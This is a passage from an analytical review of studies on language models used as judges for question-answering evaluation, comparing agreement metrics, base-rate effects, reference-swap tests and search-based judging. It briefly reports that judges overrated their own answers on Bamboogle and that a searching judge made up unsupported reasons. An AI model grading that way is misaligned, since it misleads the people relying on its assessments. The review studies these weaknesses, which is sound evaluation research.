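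AC1, another proposed replacement for kappa, works less well for this purpose. It estimates chance agreement differently and stays high when one class dominates. Zec and colleagues recommend it, and *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of language-model judges, reports it among other figures and leaves out kappa because the study's labels are skewed. But on GPT-3.5's TriviaQA answers, the program that accepts everything would have an AC1 of about 0.92, so a high AC1 doesn't show that a judge can spot wrong answers.

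Raw agreement has the same weakness. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) tested judges on 400 TriviaQA questions in *Judging the Judges*. Some judges agreed with people more than 90% of the time but still gave candidates scores more than 10 points away from the human ones.

Balanced accuracy still depends on which wrong answers are in the set, though not on how many, so a set full of near misses will lower it. All five judges in the main study had lower balanced accuracy on TriviaQA than on HotpotQA. It fell from 0.906 to 0.856 for DeepSeek, from 0.977 to 0.903 for Llama, and by more for the other three. The base rate can't explain these drops. They come largely from the same 21 wrong answers, each of which moves a judge's balanced accuracy by 0.024.

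GPT-4o made about 16 mistakes on HotpotQA, and its balanced accuracy was about 0.95 regardless of how they were split between false acceptances and false rejections. On TriviaQA, the published Macro-F1 of 0.784 is consistent with a balanced accuracy of 0.953 if GPT-4o made no false acceptances, or 0.753 if it made ten.

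## Do other studies find the same unevenness in strong judges?

Other studies also find that strong judges agree with people more on some datasets than on others, but agreement isn't usually low on TriviaQA. In a 2024 comparison, GPT-4 did about as well on TriviaQA as on HotpotQA and much worse on Natural Questions. The studies use different measures and grade candidates with different base rates, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

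### An early test on Natural Questions

Wang and colleagues ran their test in April 2023, using GPT-3.5 as the judge because OpenAI's access limits kept them from using GPT-4. It graded answers to Natural Questions from five systems: FiD (which looks up passages before answering), GPT-3.5 itself, two versions of ChatGPT, and Microsoft's search-based Bing Chat. The sample has 3,081 answers from each system except ChatGPT-4, which has 388.

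The table gives macro-F1 as published. The other columns are calculated from the judge's published precision, recall and acceptance rate. For example, the share of correct answers is the acceptance rate times precision, divided by recall.

| Candidate | Share of answers correct | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 69% | 6% | 8% | 0.926 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65% | 18% | 13% | 0.830 |
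| ChatGPT-3.5 | 73% | 19% | 15% | 0.795 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 82% | 17% | 13% | 0.772 |
| Bing Chat | 80% | 35% | 12% | 0.655 |

The judge's error rates were nearly the same for GPT-3.5, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, but its Macro-F1 fell from 0.830 to 0.772 as the share of correct answers rose. This is the same base-rate effect on a different dataset, in most cases with ten times as many answers as Badshah and Sajjad used.

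The judge rejected 6% of FiD's correct answers and 35% of Bing Chat's. The base rate doesn't affect either figure, so the gap is a real difference in grading. FiD answers in a few words, while Bing Chat uses whole sentences, often with extra detail. Wang and colleagues found that the judge tended to do worse on long answers. The judge ranked Bing Chat last of the five systems, while people ranked it second. Even text matching graded Bing Chat more accurately than the judge did (82.3% against 69.5%).

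(The table also casts doubt on a result from the same study. The published human score for ChatGPT-3.5 is 64.3%, which puts it below FiD. But the figures for the model judge and for text matching both imply 73%, which would put it above FiD, as text matching did.)

Wang and colleagues also tested TriviaQA, but their figures for it contradict each other, so we can't use them to tell whether TriviaQA is harder to grade. For example, the published human score for Bing Chat is 73.1%, but the text-matching results imply about 91%.

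### GPT-4 did worst on Natural Questions

A year later, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, compared GPT-4 with three smaller judges and with a panel of all three. The smaller judges were Command R from Cohere, where the researchers worked, Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic, and GPT-3.5. The candidate models received ten Wikipedia snippets with each question, so they didn't have to answer from memory. Professional annotators decided whether each answer contained the meaning of the reference answer.

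The table gives each grader's kappa with the annotators. "Text matching" is the looser version of exact match.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text matching | 0.651 | 0.827 | 0.662 |
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Panel of the three smaller judges | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

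Every judge did slightly better on TriviaQA than on HotpotQA, the opposite of what Badshah and Sajjad found. The differences are small, and GPT-4's gap of 0.011 isn't meaningful with 316 TriviaQA answers and 784 HotpotQA answers. But if TriviaQA's questions or its long lists of accepted answers made it much harder to grade, kappa should have dropped here too.

GPT-4 showed a different unevenness, with a kappa on Natural Questions about 0.2 lower than on the other two datasets and lower than that of plain text matching. All the other judges also did worst on Natural Questions, so part of the difficulty probably comes from the dataset, whose questions are often vague.

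Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was reasoning too much and drawing on its own knowledge when it only had to compare two answers. To test this, they changed its prompt and measured kappa on Natural Questions again.

| Prompt for GPT-4 | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Instructions only, no worked examples | 0.518 |
| Examples laid out as turns of a chat | 0.561 |
| Examples only, no instructions | 0.594 |
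| Standard prompt (instructions and examples) | 0.627 |
| Standard prompt, instructions in a separate system message | 0.637 |
| Revised instructions not to overthink | 0.725 |

The best prompt told GPT-4 not to worry about whether answers were true in the real world and described the task as "just soft matching". The improvement fits the researchers' suspicion but doesn't prove it, because they also made other small changes to the wording.

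The gap between GPT-4's best and worst prompts (0.207) is almost as large as the gap between its best and worst datasets (0.214). Prompts alone could therefore explain a difference between two studies of the same judge. Badshah and Sajjad gave GPT-4o no worked examples, which was the least successful approach for GPT-4 here.

No single prompt was best for all judges. The prompt that helped GPT-4 barely changed Haiku's kappa, lowered Command R's from 0.734 to 0.687, and cut GPT-3.5's from 0.729 to 0.509. Verga and colleagues chose the standard prompt's examples to give the best average agreement across all the judges, which partly explains GPT-4's low rank on Natural Questions. With its own prompt, GPT-4 matched GPT-3.5 but still trailed Haiku, Command R and the panel.

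The panel had the highest kappa on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, but it beat the best single judge by only 0.014 and 0.004, respectively. It came second to Haiku on HotpotQA. It cost seven to eight times less to run than GPT-4 Turbo.

Verga and colleagues also had the smaller judges and the panel grade answers from candidates that could search repeatedly, which suits multi-hop questions. GPT-4 was not a judge in this part. On HotpotQA, Command R reached a kappa of 0.886 and the panel 0.871. On Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions written to require several searches, Haiku reached 0.898 and the panel 0.896. (The HotpotQA figures need some caution. Command R and Haiku have almost identical kappas for five of the six candidates, but their overall values are 0.886 and 0.849.)

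The panel's clearer advantage was that it treated candidates more evenly. Verga and colleagues compared each judge's scores for the candidates with the human scores, and the differences had a standard deviation of 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5. On Bamboogle, each judge that was also a candidate overrated its own answers more than any other judge did. In a separate test on choosing the better of two chatbot replies, GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, whereas people ranked it fourth.

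### GPT-4 Turbo did well on TriviaQA

Thakur and colleagues tested thirteen judges on TriviaQA, two of them text-matching programs. The judges graded GPT-4 Turbo and eight versions of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which each answered the same 400 questions. These models' share of correct answers ranged from 56.0% to 91.5% and averaged about 70%.

They measured agreement with Scott's pi, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. Unlike kappa, pi assumes that both graders accept the same share of answers, so a judge that is stricter or more lenient than people scores lower on pi than on kappa. When the judge and people accept similar shares, the two measures are nearly equal.

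GPT-4 Turbo's pi was 0.87, just behind Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B at 0.88. At the average base rate, a pi of 0.87 corresponds to about 94% raw agreement. Individual human graders had a pi of 0.96 with the human majority, so even the best judges scored noticeably lower than individual people.

Thakur and colleagues also reported a figure that doesn't depend on the base rate. They modelled a judge as grading properly with probability P<sub>c</sub> and otherwise guessing, with a probability P<sub>+</sub> of guessing "correct". Under this model:

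Share of correct answers accepted = P<sub>c</sub> + (1 − P<sub>c</sub>) × P<sub>+</sub>

Share of wrong answers accepted = (1 − P<sub>c</sub>) × P<sub>+</sub>

For GPT-4 Turbo, P<sub>c</sub> was 0.87 and P<sub>+</sub> was 0.69. It therefore accepted about 96% of correct answers and 9% of wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy, which always equals (1 + P<sub>c</sub>) / 2 in this statistical model, was about 0.935.

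These error rates make it possible to estimate how GPT-4 Turbo would have scored in Badshah and Sajjad's experiment. If 70% of the answers were correct, its Macro-F1 would be about 0.93. On GPT-3.5's TriviaQA answers, 93% of which were correct, it would be about 0.86. GPT-4o actually scored 0.784 on those answers, with a margin of error of 0.07 to 0.10. It may have graded somewhat worse than GPT-4 Turbo, but the sample is too small to be sure.

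The candidate scores that were 10 to 20 points off, despite high agreement with people, came from weaker judges. GPT-4 Turbo stayed within 4.25 points for all nine candidates, scoring seven too low and two too high. The two Llama judges had a slightly higher pi but overrated Llama 2 13B Chat by 7.5 and 8.25 points.

A judge can rank candidates well without grading individual answers well. Text matching had a pi of only 0.64, but its ranking of the nine candidates correlated at 0.99 with the human ranking, slightly above GPT-4 Turbo's 0.98. Text matching undercounted every candidate's correct answers by similar amounts, so their order barely changed. A judge's errors won't always be so even, and a ranking can go badly wrong when the judge handles one candidate's style poorly, as GPT-3.5 did with Bing Chat's.

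### Incomplete answers are hard to grade

Thakur and colleagues sorted the wrong answers from one Llama 2 model by type and checked how many of each GPT-4 Turbo caught. It caught 98.3% of those that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of those that weren't specific enough.

The paper's example of an underspecified answer is "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" for a question about the Tudor monarchs. The guidelines for human graders required full detail, so this answer counted as wrong because it omits the numerals in Edward VI, Mary I and Elizabeth I. Many people would accept it. Some of GPT-4 Turbo's errors on such answers therefore reflect a looser standard of correctness rather than a failure to recognise the answer.

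Ho and colleagues found a similar weakness in a newer open judge, Qwen 2.5 72B. They pooled answers from four reading-comprehension datasets, including the multi-hop sets HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. For each type of answer, they calculated the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's.

| Answer type | Answers graded | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 16 | 1.000 |
| Number | 336 | 0.899 |
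| Name | 464 | 0.862 |
| Other text | 160 | 0.862 |
| Place | 240 | 0.771 |
| Job | 72 | 0.352 |

Eight candidates answered every question, so the 72 job answers come from only nine questions and the 16 date answers from two. We can therefore conclude very little from the perfect score for dates, and one or two awkward questions could explain much of the low score for jobs.

The examples do suggest, however, that the score is low because the judge allowed more mismatch than people did when an answer gave only part of the reference or added other claims to it. One question asked what profession Willi Forst and Elmer Clifton shared. The reference was "actor", and a candidate answered "Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer". For another question, the reference listed three professions and the candidate gave only "hip hop artist". The judge accepted both answers, but people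 rejected them.

This kind of leniency fits the suggestion that most of GPT-3.5's 21 wrong TriviaQA answers were near misses, though none of these studies tests that directly.

The evidence on whether judges favour their own answers is mixed. Ho and colleagues looked for cases where a model accepted its own answer but six other judges all rejected it. These made up 5.8% of the relevant answers for Llama 3.1 8B and less than 1% for the three other models they tested. They argue that a clear reference answer leaves little room for favouritism. But the judges in Verga and colleagues' study also had reference answers, and they still overrated their own answers on Bamboogle.

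### GPT-4o on other kinds of grading

GPT-4o's agreement with people varies far more between tasks than between question-answering datasets. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o and ten other models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with existing human judgments. The tasks include rating translations, spotting toxic messages and checking steps of reasoning, but not open-domain question answering.

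On tasks with fixed categories, GPT-4o's kappa ranged from −0.24 to 0.84 and averaged 0.28, the same average as Llama 3.1 70B. Its kappa was highest for judging how well responses followed instructions, but fell to 0.58 on a version of that test designed to mislead judges. The lowest values were for judging whether conversations were safe. GPT-4o did better on tasks with graded ratings, where its average correlation with human ratings was 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the next best model.

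Some of this variation comes from the tasks. On one of the safety datasets, a single human rater's kappa with the combined human verdict was only 0.27, so no judge could be expected to do very well. Skewed categories may have lowered other values through the kappa paradox. But on some tasks, GPT-4o did not agree well with people even though they agreed well with each other. On one set of chatbot conversations, where raters judged two properties, the human kappa was 0.88 and GPT-4o's average was 0.24.

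The task closest to grading answers is checking whether a summary is faithful to its source. GPT-4o's kappa on this task was 0.72, almost equal to the human figure of 0.74. The judge has a text to compare against, as it does in question answering with a reference, whereas judging safety or how engaging a reply is depends much more on opinion. Bavaresco and colleagues recommend checking a judge against people on the specific task before using it, and the spread in their results supports this.

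*MemSIF* (Luo, Xu and Yang, 2026) includes a more recent check that is closer to Badshah and Sajjad's experiment. It used GPT-4o to grade systems that answer questions about long stored conversations. Two annotators independently graded 440 of the answers without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts or which system had produced each answer. GPT-4o agreed with their final verdicts on 93.0% of them, with a kappa of 0.81.

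That leaves about 31 disagreements, which matter because some of the differences between systems are small. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the underlying model, the new system beat its strongest competitor by 2.29 points on one dataset. Luo and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 5.03 points, but they calculated it by resampling GPT-4o's verdicts, so it doesn't account for errors in those verdicts. If GPT-4o was slightly more lenient with one system's style of answer, the real difference could be smaller or larger. The human check also covered only answers produced with a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B.

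### Which differences remain on a common scale?

The next table shows the most comparable results. Kappa values marked with "≈" are calculated from other published figures. Balanced accuracy appears only where the published figures are enough to calculate it. A range means the value depends on how the errors split between false acceptances and false rejections.

| Study | Judge | Dataset | Share of answers correct | Published measure and value | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
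|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Natural Questions | 65–82% | Macro-F1, 0.655–0.926 | ≈ 0.36–0.85 | 0.77–0.93 |
| Verga and colleagues | GPT-4 | Natural Questions | not given | Kappa, 0.627 | 0.63 | – |
| Verga and colleagues | GPT-4 | TriviaQA | not given | Kappa, 0.841 | 0.84 | – |
| Verga and colleagues | GPT-4 | HotpotQA | not given | Kappa, 0.830 | 0.83 | – |
| Thakur and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | TriviaQA | 70% on average | Scott's pi, 0.87 | ≈ 0.87 | 0.935 |
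| Thakur and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | TriviaQA | 70% on average | Scott's pi, 0.88 | ≈ 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Badshah and Sajjad | Llama 3.1 70B | TriviaQA | 93% | Macro-F1, 0.824 | ≈ 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Ho and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 72B | Four reading sets | not given | Correlation, 0.847 | – | – |
| Badshah and Sajjad | GPT-4o | HotpotQA | 54% | Macro-F1, 0.946 | ≈ 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Badshah and Sajjad | GPT-4o | TriviaQA | 93% | Macro-F1, 0.784 | ≈ 0.57 | 0.75–0.95 |
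| Luo and colleagues | GPT-4o | Stored conversations | about 75% (implied) | Kappa, 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.87–0.96 |

Llama 3.1 70B allows the most direct comparison because it graded TriviaQA answers in two of the studies. Its kappa was about 0.88 in Thakur and colleagues' study and 0.65 in the other. With the error rates that Thakur and colleagues found, raising the base rate from 70% to 93% would lower kappa only to about 0.81. Most of the remaining gap arises because Llama rejected about 5% of GPT-3.5's correct answers in the other study, compared with about 2% of correct answers in Thakur and colleagues'. This may be because Thakur and colleagues told the models being graded to answer in a few words. The judge prompts also differed, requiring a single word in one study and an explanation as well in the other.

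GPT-4's weakness on Natural Questions probably isn't due to an uneven split between correct and wrong answers. If it misjudged 8.5% of each, its kappa would be 0.83 on an evenly split set. For the same error rates to produce a kappa of 0.63, about 90% of the Natural Questions answers would have to be correct. Wang and colleagues' best candidate reached only 82%, and Verga and colleagues included several weaker models, although Verga's models had search results to help them.

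For GPT-4o, much less of the unevenness remains after accounting for base rates. Its kappa was about 0.89 on HotpotQA, 0.81 on stored conversations and 0.57 on TriviaQA. A hypothetical judge that gives the right verdict 93% of the time, on both correct and wrong answers, would have kappas of 0.86, 0.82 and 0.62 at the same three base rates. Chance could explain the differences between these kappas and GPT-4o's. GPT-4o could still have been much worse than the hypothetical judge at catching TriviaQA's wrong answers.

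## Does GPT-4o grade by the reference answer or by what it already believes?

GPT-4o grades by both the reference answer and what it already believes. It nearly always rejects an answer that contradicts the reference, and it often rejects one that matches the reference but contradicts what it learned in training, which researchers call parametric knowledge. In this section, a model's belief means the answer it would give if asked the question directly.

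Whether a judge relies on the reference or on its own belief affects the grade only when the two disagree. Models answer questions on some subjects better than others, so how much a judge can draw on its own knowledge varies between datasets. In the study by Badshah and Sajjad, human graders accepted 94.7% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers to TriviaQA but only 56.3% of its answers to HotpotQA. When Llama is the judge, it can therefore answer nearly every TriviaQA question correctly itself, but little more than half of the HotpotQA questions.

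A judge's own belief can override the reference in ordinary grading. One question in that study was which German foreign minister signed the Treaty of Versailles. GPT-3.5 answered Hermann Müller, which matched the reference, and the human graders accepted it. Mistral 7B, as judge, marked it wrong and claimed that the foreign minister was Gustav Stresemann. Mistral 7B's belief wasn't stable, since it had named a third man, Matthias Erzberger, when it answered the same question as a candidate.

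### Replacing the reference with a wrong answer

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) created such conflicts on purpose by replacing each question's reference answer with a wrong one. They used about 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions, SciQ (science questions) and PopQA (mostly "who" questions), plus 452 from FreshQA.

The reference answer was replaced in two main ways. A random swap uses another answer of the same type from the same dataset, such as a person for a person or a number for a number. A plausible swap uses a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5. For a question about the best goalkeeper at the 2006 World Cup, the original reference was Gianluigi Buffon. The random swap was Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer, and the plausible swap was Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper.

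GPT-4o then wrote two candidate answers to each question, one stating the original reference and one stating the swapped reference. Each judge graded both answers against both references, which gives four pairings. One question asked how many University of California schools there are:

| Reference in the prompt | Candidate's answer | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (original) | 10 | Correct |
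| 10 (original) | 126 | Incorrect |
| 126 (swapped) | 126 | Correct |
| 126 (swapped) | 10 | Incorrect |

The right verdict depends only on whether the answer matches the reference in the prompt. Lee and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for the original and the swapped references and defined the gap between them:

Accuracy gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references

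With either reference, the right verdict is "correct" half the time, so a judge that accepts everything or rejects everything scores 50%.

The table shows accuracy before and after random swaps for three OpenAI models. (The GPT-4o figures for Natural Questions are calculated from its results for each pairing.)

| Dataset | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 98.5% → 49.8% | 97.8% → 56.7% | 97.6% → 95.3% |
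| Natural Questions | 96.5% → 59.2% | 98.3% → 71.1% | 98.4% → 95.7% |
| FreshQA | 97.1% → 64.3% | 98.2% → 73.4% | 97.6% → 95.1% |
| PopQA | 98.0% → 70.9% | 99.2% → 86.2% | 99.7% → 99.3% |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell the most of all thirteen judges on every dataset except SciQ, where one Llama model and three Qwen models fell further. Plausible swaps lowered its accuracy less, by 22.0 points on SciQ and by 8.4 to 13.0 points on the other three datasets.

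Lee and colleagues conclude that all judges are vulnerable and that greater capacity doesn't solve the problem. Their results support this for GPT-4o and most of the open models, but GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points. The version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before answering lost 13.8 points on SciQ, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. Size alone doesn't seem to help, but at least one newer model seems to have largely overcome the weakness.

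### What GPT-4o does when the two conflict

The next table gives the results for each pairing with a swapped reference, to show which mistakes GPT-4o made. A judge that followed the reference would accept every answer that matched it and none of the true answers, and a judge that followed its beliefs would do the reverse.

| Dataset | Random swap: matching answers accepted | Random swap: true answers accepted | Plausible swap: matching answers accepted | Plausible swap: true answers accepted |
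|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 14.0% | 14.5% | 60.5% | 6.3% |
| Natural Questions | 26.8% | 8.3% | 71.2% | 3.4% |
| FreshQA | 34.6% | 6.0% | 79.9% | 0.7% |
| PopQA | 43.3% | 1.5% | 74.4% | 0.5% |

After a random swap of the reference answer, GPT-4o rejected most answers that matched the new reference and most that matched the original, as if it required an answer to agree with both the reference and its own knowledge. On SciQ it accepted the two kinds about equally often, so its verdicts there no longer depended on which answer matched the reference.

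When GPT-4o's beliefs conflict with the reference, it mostly rejects answers it should accept, which makes a candidate's score too low. The small reasoning model Qwen3-4B would instead make scores too high. After SciQ references were randomly swapped, it accepted 92.7% of the answers that matched the new reference, but also 76.0% of the true answers.

### Strong beliefs and weak ones

The problem is worse when the model knows the subject well. Lee and colleagues suggest that SciQ produced such large falls because it tests settled scientific facts. On FreshQA, the gap was smaller for facts that change quickly, which a model is likely to be less sure of. The gap was also larger when the swapped reference was a famous person (for example, Dwayne Johnson as the actor who played the Elephant Man) than when it was an obscure one.

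In another test, Lee and colleagues asked each judge the questions directly and kept those where its answer differed from the original reference. They then used the judge's own answer as the swapped reference. On Natural Questions, the accuracy gap almost disappeared. They take this as evidence that judges can follow the grading instructions, and that the gap comes from references that conflict with what the judges believe.

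The result also suggests that this trouble is limited. On these questions, the judges did about as well with the original reference, which contradicts their belief, as with a reference they agreed with. GPT-4o's own answer differed from the reference on 327 of the 1,000 Natural Questions items, but it rejected only about 55 of the 1,000 answers that matched the original references. Even if all 55 were among those 327 items, GPT-4o accepted about 83% of the matching answers in that group.

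So real disagreements with a reference seem to do much less harm than artificial ones. One likely reason is that a model is often unsure of the answers it gets wrong. Some of the 327 may also be differences of wording. For one question, the reference was "separationism" and GPT-4o said "secularism".

### Prompts that try to enforce the reference

Lee and colleagues tried four changes to GPT-4o's prompt. The figures are accuracy gaps in percentage points under random swaps, so lower is better.

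| Prompt | SciQ | Natural Questions | FreshQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 37.3 | 32.8 | 27.1 |
| Told to use only the reference | 34.1 | 22.5 | 21.5 | 18.5 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 25.9 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 66.2 | 40.3 | 35.0 | 15.7 |
| Reasoning, with a majority vote over several attempts | 65.4 | 42.7 | 39.6 | 16.7 |

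The plain instruction worked best overall and reduced the gap by roughly a third. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) already uses a similar instruction in its grading prompt, which tells the judge to decide from the information given and not to rely on external knowledge. Such an instruction would probably reduce the problem for GPT-4o but not eliminate it.

Asking GPT-4o for reasoning made its grading worse on three of the four datasets. The 66.2-point gap on SciQ means it graded at most 34% of answers correctly with swapped references, fewer than if it had rejected every answer. It must have accepted at least 32% of the true answers that contradicted the reference, up from 14.5% with the standard prompt, so reasoning moved it closer to grading by belief alone.

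Lee and colleagues read 50 cases that GPT-4o had graded correctly with the standard prompt but wrongly after reasoning. In all 50, it appealed to its own knowledge. In one, the swapped reference named the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The candidate gave the same name, but GPT-4o rejected it because the answer should have been Shere Khan. The 50 cases don't show how often this happens, since they were chosen because the grading had gone wrong. With plausible swaps, however, reasoning reduced the gap on all four datasets, for example from 10.9 to 2.3 points on PopQA.

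### How far do the swaps resemble ordinary grading?

No real dataset lists Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy, and a human grader might also hesitate to mark that answer correct. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some of the pairs look implausible. They argue that they needed artificial swaps to control the conflict between the reference and the model's knowledge, and that a judge should follow the reference whether or not it matches what the model has learned.

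That is a reasonable defence of the experiment as a test of whether judges follow instructions, but the drops in accuracy don't show how often GPT-4o errs in practice. The worst failure occurs only when the reference is wrong, GPT-4o detects the error, and the candidate gives the same wrong answer. With the original references, GPT-4o's accuracy was between 96.5% and 99.1%.

Plausible swaps better indicate how GPT-4o would grade on datasets with outdated or mistaken references, because real mistakes tend to be believable. Even with plausible swaps, GPT-4o rejected 20% to 40% of the answers that matched the reference.

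The prompt for the original candidate answers asked for a paragraph of two to five sentences, while the prompt for the swapped answers asked for a single sentence. This mismatch is a flaw in the test material, but it probably didn't cause GPT-4o's falls, since GPT-5 accepted more than 98% of the swapped answers when they matched the reference.

Lee and colleagues tested neither HotpotQA nor TriviaQA. Most trivia questions, like SciQ questions, are about stable facts that large models know well. If GPT-4o's beliefs led it to reject answers that matched the reference, this would be more likely on TriviaQA than on HotpotQA, but no published result tests this.

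### Judging without a reference answer

Removing the reference shows how much a judge depended on it. Badshah and Sajjad did this with four judges, though not with GPT-4o. On HotpotQA, the judges' Macro-F1 fell from 0.910–0.987 to 0.470–0.680, and the results on AmbigQA and Natural Questions were similar. On TriviaQA, Macro-F1 fell by only 0.016 on average, and it rose slightly in 4 of the 16 pairings of judge and candidate.

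The next table shows how many of GPT-3.5's wrong answers each judge accepted. The counts are calculated from the published acceptance rates and scores.

| Judge | HotpotQA (138 wrong), with reference | HotpotQA, without | TriviaQA (21 wrong), with reference | TriviaQA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2 | 102 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0 | 108 | 10 | 9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 6 | 102 | 5 | 7 |
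| Mistral 7B | 5 | 112 | 5 | 5 |

On HotpotQA, the judges accepted 77% of the wrong answers without a reference, compared with 2% when they had one. They did not know enough to spot the mistakes, and they gave the candidate the benefit of the doubt. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes the same tendency in its review of earlier research, which found that judges without a reference over-credit wrong answers. (It adds that judges who have only a reference inherit whatever gaps the reference has.)

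On TriviaQA, the reference answer made almost no difference. The judges may already have known the answers, and some of the 21 wrong answers may have been bad enough to recognise without a reference. Either explanation makes it somewhat less likely that most of the 21 were near misses, since a reference should help most with those.

Llama also rejected about as many correct trivia answers with the reference (14) as without it (15). If these were mostly the same answers, Llama's beliefs would explain the rejections better than the long lists of accepted answers that Badshah and Sajjad blame. They don't publish the individual verdicts, so this is a guess.

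A simple rule would fit both experiments: a judge accepts an answer unless the reference or a strong belief contradicts it. On HotpotQA, where its beliefs are weak, the judge relies almost entirely on the reference to catch wrong answers. GPT-4o's HotpotQA score of 0.946 would then mainly measure how well it compares an answer with a reference, while its TriviaQA score of 0.784 would reflect both comparison and its own knowledge.

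### Letting the judge search the web

A judge without a reference can also look for evidence. In *SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025), the judge writes a search query, reads the top three results, summarises them, and notes whether they support the candidate's answer. It repeats this three times, writing each new query to fill the gaps in what it has found, and then gives its verdict.

The judges were GPT-3.5, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o. The paper's tables label GPT-4o-mini as "GPT-4o", so a reader could easily mistake its results for those of the larger model.

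Three graduate researchers graded 300 answers from each candidate on AmbigQA and on HotpotQA. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's kappa with their majority verdict. The last column gives GPT-4's kappa when it graded the same answers with the reference and without searching.

| Dataset | Candidate | GPT-4o-mini, no search | GPT-4o-mini, with search | GPT-4 with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
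| AmbigQA | GPT-4o-mini | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| AmbigQA | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-3.5 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o-mini | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| HotpotQA | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

Searching roughly doubled GPT-4o's agreement with human graders in every row. On HotpotQA, searching was still less reliable than using a reference answer, by a wide margin for GPT-3.5's answers. On AmbigQA, it was more reliable than using a reference, which is surprising because the human graders were also told to use the reference as their main standard.

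The best result depended heavily on the search engine. The kappa of 0.91 on AmbigQA came from using Serper, and it fell to 0.85 with Brave and 0.70 with Tavily. On HotpotQA, kappa was between 0.67 and 0.71 with all three. A single Serper search with no follow-up gave 0.65 on AmbigQA and 0.58 on HotpotQA, so much of the improvement came from the first query. The full procedure makes ten calls to the model and takes about 26 seconds per answer, compared with less than two seconds for an ordinary verdict.

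A judge that searches for evidence can still use its own beliefs. The final prompt allows it to fall back on its own knowledge when the evidence is inconclusive. Badshah and colleagues examined 100 of the judge's disagreements with people and attributed 13% to reasons it made up when the evidence was inconclusive. For example, it decided that Sarah Michelle Gellar had starred in the television series *Roseanne*, although none of the evidence supported this. In the largest group, 32%, the judge had accurate evidence but reasoned to the wrong conclusion.

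### Answers that change over time

A model's beliefs about recent events can be out of date because its training data ends at some point. Badshah and Sajjad saw this in their FreshQA results. One question asked when the New England Patriots had last played the Miami Dolphins. The candidate answer was January 1, 2023, and the reference answer was November 24, 2024. The judge, which they don't name, accepted the candidate answer, with the explanation that it "matches the information provided."

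The reference was in the prompt, so this was a failure to read or follow it. GPT-4o rarely made that mistake in the swap experiment, where it accepted at most 6.0% of FreshQA answers that contradicted a swapped reference.

Badshah and Sajjad write that judges consistently accept wrong answers to time-sensitive questions, but the overall acceptance rates on FreshQA don't show a general leniency. The judge accepted more answers than people did in only 10 of the 25 pairings of judge and candidate. With GPT-3.5 as the candidate, people accepted 70.7% of answers, Llama 51.7% and Mistral 7B 83.3%. Macro-F1 ranged from 0.614 to 0.835 across the 25 pairings, well below the usual level on HotpotQA.

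Errors in the human verdicts may explain some of that low agreement. The human graders marked 81.7% of Mistral 7B's FreshQA answers correct, which is more than they did for GPT-3.5 and about twice Mistral's 40.0% on HotpotQA. That is hard to believe for a small model without web access. In the search study, GPT-4 had the reference answers and accepted only 35% of GPT-3.5's FreshQA answers. Text matching accepted about 25% in both studies, so the two sets of answers were probably similar in quality.

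The swap experiment is more encouraging about GPT-4o. Lee and colleagues used an August 2024 snapshot of the model and FreshQA references from August 2025, so some answers could have changed after the model's release. With the original references, GPT-4o still graded at least 97% of the answers correctly. The test was easier than ordinary grading because each answer plainly stated or contradicted the reference, and it left out questions with false premises. Still, the result suggests that an up-to-date reference can largely make up for outdated knowledge.

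Without a reference, outdated knowledge is a bigger problem. GPT-4o-mini accepted 81% of its own FreshQA answers when it couldn't search and 57% when it could, while GPT-4 with the references accepted 45%. Searching also raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with GPT-4's verdicts, from 70% to 91% on GPT-3.5's answers and from 59% to 78% on its own answers. No humans graded the FreshQA answers in that study. In one case, the candidate answer was that baseball's last perfect game was Félix Hernández's in August 2012, but the search found Domingo Germán's from June 2023.

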